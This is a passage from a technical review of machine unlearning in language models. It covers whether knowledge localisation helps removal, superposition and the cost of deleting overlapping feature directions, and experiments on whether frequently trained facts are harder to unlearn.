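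Lee and colleagues also wondered whether the usual losses were too indirect to benefit from knowing where the knowledge was, so they trained the MLP outputs at each layer to match those of the reference model. Changing the random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the vectors that held the knowledge. This makes sense because an MLP's output is a sum. If some value vectors add an unwanted contribution, others can be trained to cancel it. The outputs then look right, but the weights still hold the original trace along with what cancels it, and further training might undo the cancellation. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge came back.

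In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal records. They divided 1,200 fictitious people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups were to be forgotten and the other three kept.

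Because the location is known, Boglioni and colleagues could measure how precisely an unlearning method targets it. They scored each weight by how much the method had changed it, or by how much of the change from learning the records the method had reversed. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested SimNPO and two methods that choose a location before making changes: AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which uses gradients. They also built an oracle that could change only the correct weights. The table gives the results for forgetting email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model.

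| Method | Precision | Forgotten addresses: tokens still correct | Kept records: tokens correct | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods did much better than chance at changing the right weights, and the other kinds of record gave similar precision scores. MemFlex matched the oracle in every other column of the table, but it reduced the average probability of correct answers about people the model was meant to remember to nearly zero, while the oracle left it at 99.9%. Those answers were still the model's top choice after MemFlex.

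A bigger difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's records and then prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many of the email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle fewest. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driving licences.

This is encouraging for localisation, but the comparison is less controlled than the one by Lee and colleagues because the oracle differed from the other methods in more than location. SimNPO and AlphaEdit had other objectives. MemFlex also combined gradient ascent with a retain term, but it weighted the two terms differently and trained for 20 epochs, compared with the oracle's 200. A version of the oracle restricted to a random set of weights would have shown how much of its advantage came from location. The oracle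 also could not overwrite the weights reserved for the people to keep, because the design stored them in different weights from the people to forget, which ordinary training does not do.

### Where choosing the location helped

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that causal tracing often identifies the wrong components for removing a fact. Recalling a fact takes at least two stages. Some components look up the fact and add it to the activations, and others extract it and put it in the form the prompt requires. The extraction components strongly affect the output and serve many facts, so methods that select components by their effect on the output tend to choose them. Disabling them stops the model from answering in one format but leaves the fact in the activations, so a prompt in another format can still retrieve it.

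They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations at each layer and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they edited components chosen by causal tracing, random components of the same total size, and the whole model.

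Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives did. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models edited at traced locations recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited at traced locations. This result is weaker evidence than the others because similar classifiers had been used to help choose the lookup layers.

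The advantage was also narrower than these results suggest. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, it made little difference which location they chose. That task is closer to removing a whole subject than to correcting a few facts. In their main experiments, they replaced facts with false ones, which is easier to measure than forgetting but is a different goal.

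Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, found a benefit in models that take both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people, so that a face would bring up a name, home town and occupation, and then used three methods to look for the layers involved. Causal tracing, with a different person's photograph in place of noise, pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. To check that these weights stored the facts, they copied them into a model that had never learned about the people. Copying the MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what copying both MLP and attention weights did, and copying the attention weights alone restored 58%. They also compared the gradients for questions about identity with those for questions about visible details, such as hair colour. Of the parts they examined, the two sets of gradients overlapped least in the MLPs.

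They then applied NPO to different layers of one model. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 84.0% of the questions about the people it was meant to forget and 83.4% of those about the people it was meant to remember.

| Layers changed | People to forget: correct | People to keep: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs ranked highest by tracing | 50.0% | 76.8% |
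| MLPs ranked in the middle | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs ranked lowest | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers with the largest effects | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The highest-ranked MLPs beat the middle-ranked ones on both measures. The comparison with the lowest-ranked and random layers is harder to interpret, because those models had largely stopped working. A gentler setting might have produced less forgetting and less damage. Ko and colleagues also excluded the first two layers from their chosen set. If the random and lowest-ranked sets included those layers, that could explain part of the damage.

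### Why the experiments disagree

Location means different things in these studies. Lee and colleagues scattered both their correct and their random vectors throughout the network, so the two sets could serve much the same function, and either could compensate for the other. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of a process. Changing an extraction layer cannot prevent an earlier layer from looking up the fact. So the stage may matter a great deal, and the exact weights within it much less.

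The studies also measured success differently. Location made no difference when Lee and colleagues scored how well the models could still produce the answers, but it did when Guo and colleagues changed the question format and retrained on related facts. The results for email addresses in *LACUNA* show both patterns, since MemFlex looked as good as the oracle until further training brought the addresses back. Location may therefore matter little for stopping an answer but more for keeping it from returning. The evidence is still thin, because the *LACUNA* oracle differed from the other methods in more than location and resisted further training no better than SimNPO for phone numbers and licences.

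The location of knowledge may also change during unlearning. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tracked circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, while they fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attention parts of the circuits changed considerably, while the MLP parts were more stable. On arithmetic, fine-tuning only the components in the original circuit worked better than fine-tuning everything, but no better than fine-tuning the same number of random components. Using the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning improved the results substantially, because the original circuit had left out components that full fine-tuning brings into use.

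They suggest that localisation looks effective because researchers mostly test it on facts, which depend heavily on the more stable MLPs. In their unlearning experiments on biological knowledge, changing only the located components gave 73.6% forgetting and 45.7% retained accuracy, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% for random components. For induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, the located components gave 95.5% and 36.7%, and random ones gave 95.2% and 35.9%. Localisation therefore helped slightly with knowledge and hardly at all with the skill. This is only one skill, but the result suggests that the successes with athletes and invented people may not extend to abilities such as coding.

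### Whether frequent knowledge is more widely distributed

Like the studies of memorisation, these experiments do not test whether a fact's frequency in training is related to how widely it is spread through the network. They compare different locations for the same facts, or different kinds of task, but not how many components frequent and rare facts depend on in the same model. Other researchers may have measured this, but the result cannot be inferred from the localisation work described here.

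Two of Chen and colleagues' findings bear indirectly on whether heavy training spreads a capability across more of the network. When they trained a task alongside another that drew on broader abilities, more components took part and the circuits moved further. This resembles the predicted spreading, but they varied the breadth of the other task, not the frequency of the first. Circuits also moved less for tasks the model had already mastered, although one such task, predicting gendered pronouns, still moved a great deal. If heavy training usually fixes a capability in place, it could make the capability easier to target.

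*LACUNA* provides evidence that heavy training on repeated facts doesn't have to spread them across a network. The training data contained 3.4 billion tokens of records, questions and answers about 1,200 people, or nearly 3 million tokens per person. Boglioni and colleagues restricted the learning of each group's records to 5% of the weights, and the models still learned many of the records. The models could not do so reliably with 1% or 2%, and they memorised more when all the weights could change. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised.

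Other researchers expect knowledge to be stored more widely in practice. Ko and colleagues warn that knowledge about real people whose details recur across the web may be less clearly localised than the knowledge they studied. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that memorised information is distributed and that edits to a small fixed region leave some of it behind. Their method disables each layer in turn, measures how much this changes the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, and updates the layers with the largest changes. The same measurements could show whether frequent texts depend on more layers than rare ones, but the researchers use them to choose which layers to update.

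The *Hubble* models are well suited to a direct test of whether frequent facts are spread more widely through the network, because their training data includes biographies inserted a random number of times. A researcher could trace each biography, or copy progressively more weights into a model not trained on it, and record how many components it took to restore a fixed share of the original recall. The share should be fixed because a model usually assigns higher probability to frequent facts. If the researcher instead counted every component whose effect exceeded an absolute threshold, frequent facts would appear more widely spread even if they used the same components as rare ones.

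## How features share space, and what removing one costs the others

Even knowledge stored in a single layer can be hard to remove cleanly, because the same layer may store other knowledge. A layer's activations, often a few thousand numbers, form a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think networks represent features (properties of the input, such as "this word is a city") as directions in this space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activations move in its direction. An edit can change one feature without affecting another if their directions are at right angles, but not if they overlap.

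A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Superposition fits in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

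$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each output. The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. The output for another feature $j$ should then be 0, but it receives $W_j\cdot W_i+b_j$. Without the ReLU, this interference always adds at least as much error as representing an extra feature removes, so the network does best to represent only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU removes negative interference without adding error, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference. Overlap then causes errors mainly when several overlapping features are active at once, which is rare if features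 are sparse.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop either feature, or keep both by giving them opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$. Say each is active with probability $p$, feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance $I$. Opposite directions cause errors only when both features are active, because they then partly cancel. The expected losses, with no bias on shared features, are:

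| What the network does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps both, in opposite directions | $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ |
| Drops feature 2 | $I\,(p/3-p^2/4)$ |
| Drops feature 1 | $p/3-p^2/4$ |

When the two features are equally important, sharing is best as long as $p$ is below 4/7 (about 0.57). When feature 2 is ten times as important, sharing is best only if $p$ is below 0.16. Above that, the loss is lowest if the network drops feature 1 and gives feature 2 the whole dimension. Sparsity therefore favours sharing, but a feature that is much more important than the other is more likely to get its own dimension.

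Elhage and colleagues found the same outcomes with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the two most important got a dimension each and the network dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five fitted in, arranged as a pentagon. To measure how much of a dimension each feature has, they used a ratio equivalent to

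$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$. $D_i$ is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for a corner of the pentagon, and 0 for a feature the network has dropped.

### Why frequent features should be easier to remove

In the toy model with 20 features in five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features as sparsity increased and reached the most important ones last. If heavy training entangles a capability with others, frequent and important features should instead overlap more than rare ones.

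Elhage and colleagues also started with five equally important features, arranged in a pentagon and each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. Training moved the other directions away from that feature when it was more frequent and closer to it when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, explains that a frequent feature is active in more examples, so the same overlap adds more to the loss.

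The pattern also appears in larger versions of the model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it on 10,000 equally important features. When the features were also equally frequent and the layer was too narrow, the network represented some and dropped others that were no different. When frequencies varied, it was more likely to keep the frequent ones, and these took up more of the space.

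In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) controlled the amount of superposition by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With weak superposition, only the most frequent features were free of interference. With strong superposition, every feature overlapped with others, but the most frequent ones overlapped nearly as little as the geometry allows, and rarer ones overlapped more.

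On this account, deleting a frequent feature's direction should damage the other features less than deleting a rare one's. It is uncertain how far this holds outside the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped depends on the data distribution, the activation function and the training objective. It also reports that random starting weights and regularisation can make a neuron respond to several features even when each could have its own dimension. In those cases, being frequent may do little to keep a feature from sharing.

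### What could reverse the prediction

The toy model has no later layers, so nothing depends on its features. In a language model, a feature matters to the loss because later layers use it to improve predictions. That use gives the feature a clean direction, but it could also make deleting the feature more harmful. For example, a feature meaning "this text is Python code" might barely overlap with others in its layer. Deleting it would leave the other directions intact but could still disrupt every later step that uses it, such as predicting indentation.

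Redundant copies of a feature could also reverse the prediction. The toy model has one hidden layer and one direction per feature, but a language model can add the same information at several layers, as the editing experiments by Hase and colleagues suggested. If heavy training creates more copies, deleting one will leave the others in place. The toy-model studies did not test this.

A heavily trained capability may also use more features. Deleting $k$ directions from a layer with $m$ dimensions removes, on average, a fraction $k/m$ of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, deleting 40 directions removes about 1%, and deleting 400 removes about 10%. If more training on chemistry adds features for finer distinctions between compounds, removing chemistry could do more damage to other capabilities, even though each chemistry feature has a clean direction.

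Most of these experiments used independent features, while many features in real text occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur in pairs, the network put the members of a pair at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged them into one direction if it had less still. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that overlap can be useful when two features usually appear together, because interference from one pushes the output for the other in the right direction. A capability that training exercises alongside many others might therefore share directions with them because sharing reduces the loss. That would depend on which other capabilities occur with it in the data, not simply on how often it appears.

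### The cost of deleting one of two overlapping directions

The damage from overlap follows from a short calculation. Let feature A, which a developer wants to keep, have direction $u$, and let feature B, the target, have direction $v$. Both have length 1, and their overlap is $\rho=u^\top v$, the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest way to delete B is to project it out, using the matrix $P=I-vv^\top$. This turns A's direction into

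$$Pu=u-\rho v,\qquad \|Pu\|^2=1-\rho^2$$

so A loses a fraction $\rho^2$ of its squared length.

A cleverer linear map can delete B and leave A exactly as it was. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that such a map must amplify something else. Split $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part along a direction $s$ of length 1, at right angles to $v$:

$$u=\rho v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$$

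If $Pv=0$ and $Pu=u$, then applying $P$ to both sides gives

$$Ps=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The map therefore stretches $s$ by a factor of $(1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}$. No map can do better, and this one reaches the limit while leaving every direction at right angles to both features unchanged:

$$P=I-\frac{v\,(v-\rho u)^\top}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Overlap $\rho$ | Squared length of A left after projecting B out | Least amplification if A stays intact |
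|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | about 2.29 |
| 0.99 | about 0.02 | about 7.09 |

At an overlap of 0.99, the edit preserves A but makes any noise or third feature that lies along $s$ about seven times larger.

If A and B point in opposite directions, so that $u=-v$, no linear map can delete B and keep A, because any linear map that sends $v$ to zero also sends $-v$ to zero. Such opposite pairs are one of the toy model's standard arrangements.

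A partial deletion can be gentler. Suppose the map changes A by at most $\delta$, leaves at most $\epsilon$ of B, and amplifies nothing by more than $K$. Samanta and colleagues showed that

$$\delta+|\rho|\,\epsilon\ \ge\ 1-K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With an overlap of 0.9 and no amplification ($K=1$), deleting B completely changes A by at least 56% of its length. Leaving 30% of B in place lowers that minimum to about 29%. The hypothesis about heavy training describes this same tradeoff between leaving traces and doing damage, but here the tradeoff results from overlap, regardless of what caused the overlap.

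### Silencing an output while the feature remains

These limits apply to linear edits of the activations. A ReLU output is not linear, so training can suppress the output for B without affecting A, even when the two features point in opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues tested what remains of B afterwards.

Their network compresses 16 features into four numbers. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. The encoder, which compresses the input, and the decoder, which reconstructs it, have separate weights. In the main experiments the researchers gave A and B opposite directions and kept the encoder fixed. They then added a penalty for any output on B and continued training the decoder.

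They compared this with two ways of editing the four numbers themselves. One projected out B's direction. The other was LEACE, a method for concept erasure that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. LEACE takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations and the covariance $c$ between the activations and a label, here whether B is present. It then replaces each activation $h$ by

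$$\mu+\left(I-\frac{c\,c^\top\Sigma^{+}}{c^\top\Sigma^{+}c}\right)(h-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of $\Sigma$. The matrix sends $c$ to zero, so the activations no longer correlate with the label. On the data used to fit it, no linear predictor can then detect the concept better than a constant guess, and LEACE achieves this with the smallest average change to the activations. It does not promise to preserve any other particular feature.

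The table gives averages over 30 networks. AUROC is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change to the network | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A | Average error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
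| Train B's output to stay silent | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Projection and LEACE both more than doubled the error on A. A network that always output zero for A would have an error of roughly 0.04, so these edits effectively destroyed A along with B. Training the network to output zero for B did no damage to A.

But the networks still held information about B. In a larger set of 100 networks with opposite directions, Samanta and colleagues restored one number, the bias on B's output, to its value before suppression, and detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. Training had mostly pushed the score for B below zero, where the ReLU turned it into zero, but the score still rose when B was present. Recovery was only partial. At a threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Perfect recovery was impossible because the four numbers record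 only the difference between A and B. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

In this model, a suppressed feature can come back with or without overlap. In networks where A and B started at right angles, restoring the bias brought detection to 0.811, almost the same as with opposite directions. Overlap does explain why deletion does damage in this model.

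When the encoder could also learn during suppression, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching networks with a fixed encoder. The length of B's direction had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023. A linear classifier could no longer detect B in the four numbers, though a more flexible one based on decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise reduced that to chance, so the remaining trace was faint.

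To find out what had weakened B, the researchers trained only the outputs for the other 15 features. B's direction still shrank to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, it kept its full length. Their explanation is that B occurs independently of the other features, so it disturbs their outputs without helping to predict them. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the loss on the retained outputs is

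$$L_R(v)=L_R(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top H v$$

Here $v$ is B's contribution to the activations (no longer scaled to length 1), $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of features, and $H$ measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. The second term is never negative, so training on the retained outputs shrinks the part of B that interferes with them.

Entanglement can make a capability easier or harder to remove, depending on whether the entangled features are related. Interference between unrelated features can help ordinary training remove the target. But if the target is related to the features worth keeping, it may help predict them, so the same training may preserve it. Knowledge in a language model is often related in this way.

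The result also depended on a very simple readout. Restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538 when the researchers added a trainable layer between the encoder and the output. In 30 networks that learned their own directions from the start, detection rose from 0.540 to 0.658, well below the result with imposed opposite directions. All the features were equally frequent, so these experiments tested the effects of overlap, not whether heavy training produces it.

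### Removing a clause from a logical formula

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested whether shared components make removed knowledge easier to recover. Combinatorial interpretability is a way of working out what a small network has learned by reading its weights directly. The two-layer networks learned formulas that are true when at least one of several clauses is true, such as "$x_6$, $x_{15}$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{10}$ are all true" or "$x_9$, $x_3$, $x_0$ and $x_7$ are all true". Each clause stood for one piece of knowledge. Some first-layer neurons had visibly positive weights on the variables of one or more clauses, while others reduced false positives.

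The researchers removed a clause by gradient ascent, task-vector subtraction, or distillation, in which a new network starts from random weights and learns to copy the old one on the remaining clauses only. They then trained the resulting network further and checked whether it could again recognise at least 80% of the examples of the removed clause. Training on the removed clause always brought it back quickly, and even training only on the other clauses often brought it back. The table shows how often this happened within 60 rounds of further training.

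| Method of removal | Clauses with no variables in common | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

The clause returned more often when it shared variables with other clauses, as we would expect if entanglement helps removed knowledge return. However, the researchers chose each method's settings using formulas without shared variables, so the methods may have removed the clause less thoroughly from formulas with shared variables.

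The method of removal mattered even more than sharing. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction left the weights that encoded the clause pointing in almost exactly the same directions as before (cosine distances of 0.017 or less). After distillation, the new weights were about as different from the old ones as two unrelated directions (distances of about 1), and the clause is hard to recover because the new network never learned it.

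Kodama and colleagues also compared how the weights changed during recovery with how they changed during removal. After task-vector subtraction, the two changes lay almost entirely along the same line. The researchers interpret this as further training reversing the removal instead of moving the weights at random. The result supports their interpretation but doesn't settle it, because the measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line. It also compares short lists of four to eight weights that play the same role in a clause and may tend to move together anyway.

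### Overlap in language models

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their model would apply to real networks. Later measurements suggest that language models use superposition, but that most pairs of features overlap very little.

Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap between tokens was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the layer. In a model with a width of 4,096, the typical overlap would be about 0.016, and projecting out one token's direction would remove about 0.02% of another token's squared length on average. This average doesn't show whether frequent tokens overlap less than rare ones, as the toy model predicts. Tokens are also much simpler than facts or skills, so the result may not extend to those.

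A few pairs can also overlap heavily even when the average overlap is low. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured overlap between 128 facts in 11 language models. Using the keys from the editing method ROME, they calculated how far an edit to one fact would move the output for another, as a fraction of the intended change. Most values were near zero, and closer to it in larger models, but a few were very high. In the first layer of GPT-J, the value was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. The value was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has processed little context, so some of this overlap may come from spelling rather than stored facts.

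Unlearning one entity can damage a model's knowledge of others that overlap with it. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between entities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, after rescaling the activations so that directions common to all entities did not dominate. They then unlearned entities whose overlap with certain others was at least 0.9 in one or more layers. Scores for knowledge of those others, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 when the same number of randomly chosen entities were unlearned instead.

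The researchers searched up to 100,000 entities for pairs with high overlap, so the large drop is not typical of unlearning. They also matched the two groups by number but not by how thoroughly the models forgot them, so stronger forgetting could explain some of the difference. Even so, unrelated entities lost only 0.082 when the models unlearned the overlapping ones, which suggests the damage fell mostly on close neighbours. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Li, Zhu and colleagues sorted entities by how often they appear in training data, so it is unclear whether heavily trained entities have more or fewer close neighbours.

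## Direct tests of whether frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn

Researchers can test the hypothesis about heavy training without looking inside a network. They apply the same unlearning method to knowledge that appeared often in the training data and knowledge that appeared rarely, then compare how much of each survives and what else the model loses. Most of these experiments have found frequent knowledge harder to remove. It is less clear that frequency itself is the reason, because frequent facts also tend to appear in more wordings, have more connections to other facts and have higher probability under the model before unlearning.

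Early work concerned memorised text, and researchers usually scored a forget set by the average memorisation of its passages. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024) pointed out that an average can hide failures. Suppose a model scores 30% on text it has never seen. A forget set that also averages 30% after unlearning may still contain passages that score above 60%, which an attacker can extract. Other passages may score far below 30%, and someone with access to the weights can exploit these unnaturally low scores too. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou therefore measured and controlled forgetting separately for each passage. According to Krishnan and colleagues, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's experiments on GPT-Neo models established that verbatim memorisation makes unlearning harder. Since memorisation rises with repetition, frequently repeated facts seemed likely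 to be harder to unlearn as well.

### Frequent and rare people in small models

To test this, Krishnan and colleagues divided their 10,000 invented people into four groups. One group, half of the total, contained people the model should remember. Two groups of about 1,670 people each were candidates for unlearning, and the biographies in one appeared ten times as often as in the other. The last group, about 1,660 people, was in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so it could reveal side effects of unlearning.

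They trained four GPT-2-style models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on everyone's biographies and on questions about the people to remember. By the end, the models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy. They also correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other three groups, despite having trained on no questions about those people. The models learned about the frequent group faster than the rare group, but reached similar final accuracy on both.

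The researchers then made the model unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the rare group, using only questions and answers, not the biographies. A model that fails the questions but still completes the biographies has therefore kept knowledge of that attribute.

With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell well below 20% for both groups. But the model correctly completed about 20 percentage points more of the biographies after unlearning the frequent group than after unlearning the rare one. Accuracy on questions about the uninvolved people also fell by about 25 points, and their biography completion fell by about 10. Accuracy on the people in the retain set never fell below 99%, so checking only that set would have missed this damage.

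The same pattern held for SimNPO, other attributes and other model sizes. Refusal training was the exception, because it left the biographies of both groups almost intact. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised "I don't know", a response they had never seen in pretraining.

Larger models lost their ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies, which Krishnan and colleagues interpret as a sign that complete erasure gets harder with size. However, they unlearned the two larger models with a lower learning rate (0.00008, versus 0.0002 for the two smaller ones) and gave the retain term more weight. These gentler settings could explain at least part of the trend, though they can't explain the gap between frequently and rarely mentioned people within each model.

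That gap may exist because the frequent group kept a well-practised way of completing biographies, not a generally stronger memory of the fact. All the extra training on the frequent people consisted of biographies, and the gap appeared in biography completion. The biographies also always listed the attributes in the same order, so a prompt that stops just before the employer gives many more clues than a question, which gives only the name.

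### Real facts, counted in the training data

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to real knowledge using OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training set, Dolma, is public. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. They sorted the facts into three equal groups by count, unlearned up to 100 facts from the top or bottom group, and used the middle group as the retain set.

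| Kind of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

They tested the models with reworded questions. They also showed the models a question with its correct answer and measured the probability the model gave to "True" as opposed to "False".

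For a similar loss of general ability, unlearning removed the rare facts more thoroughly than the frequent ones on both tests. In some cases the models stopped answering the reworded questions about frequent facts, but even then they scored at least 99% on the true-or-false test, so they could apparently still identify answers they no longer gave. Refusal training also removed rare facts more effectively than frequent ones.

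This comparison comes closer than the first to testing the tradeoff between forgetting and damage, because it takes the loss of general ability into account. The size of that loss depends on the test. Unlearning reduced the models' ability to answer questions without examples but did not lower their scores on short versions of two multiple-choice exams. Krishnan and colleagues also had difficulty finding suitable settings, and the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

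The frequent and rare facts also differed in kind. The most frequent Wikipedia questions included which continent Canada, Libya and Mozambique are in, which is fairly easy to guess because there are few possible answers. The rare ones included which company published *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*. A model that had forgotten both equally would still do better on the continents. The comparison of capitals avoids this problem because every question has the same form, but Beijing is more familiar than Oranjestad in other ways too.

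### Three wordings instead of one

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the number of wordings used to train each fact, for the facts to keep as well as the facts to forget. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on invented facts, each in either one wording or three. Some facts were about the families and lives of 100 people, and others were about the fictional authors in TOFU. They then made the models unlearn a random selection of facts, using gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, and tested them on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

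For each model, they divided every score by its value before unlearning, plotted the whole retain-forget curve, and measured the area under it. An area of 0.5 means the facts to forget and the facts to keep disappeared at the same rate, so the method was not selective. Higher areas mean it was more selective. The table gives the areas for gradient ascent with one text per fact.

| Training texts | 7-billion model, family facts | 2-billion model, family facts | 7-billion model, authors |
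|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of everything | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings of facts to forget, one of the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One wording of facts to forget, three of the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings of everything | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Three wordings of the target made unlearning less selective in all three columns and in nearly every other combination of model, data and method tested. Three wordings of the facts to keep usually made unlearning more selective. The differences are modest, and even the best result is far from perfectly selective.

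The bottom row counts against the simple hypothesis that heavy training alone makes a fact hard to remove. The models in that row had trained on the target facts as heavily as those in the second row, so unlearning should have been about equally selective in both. Instead, it was more selective in the bottom row, where everything had three wordings, and even slightly more selective than when everything had one. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on how well the model learned the target relative to the knowledge around it. If this also holds for pretraining, a frequent fact among other frequent facts might be no harder to isolate than a rare fact among rare ones.

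Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording gives the model's knowledge a more orderly structure, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on biographies implied. They didn't examine the models' internals to check. A simpler explanation is that variety made the facts the model was meant to keep more robust, and that this outweighed the effect of the stronger targets.

They also used the same number of passes over the data whether a fact had one wording or three, so a fact with three wordings had three times as many exposures. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra wordings or the extra exposures made the difference.

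### Facts that share a passage

How the training text combines facts made a bigger difference than the number of wordings. In another set of experiments, Wu and colleagues trained models on passages that each covered many facts about one person, again in three versions. They tried to remove single facts from these passages and, separately, everything about a few people. They also wrote passages in which each fact had its own sentence. These are the areas for the 7-billion-parameter model on the family facts, where unlearning used one text per fact:

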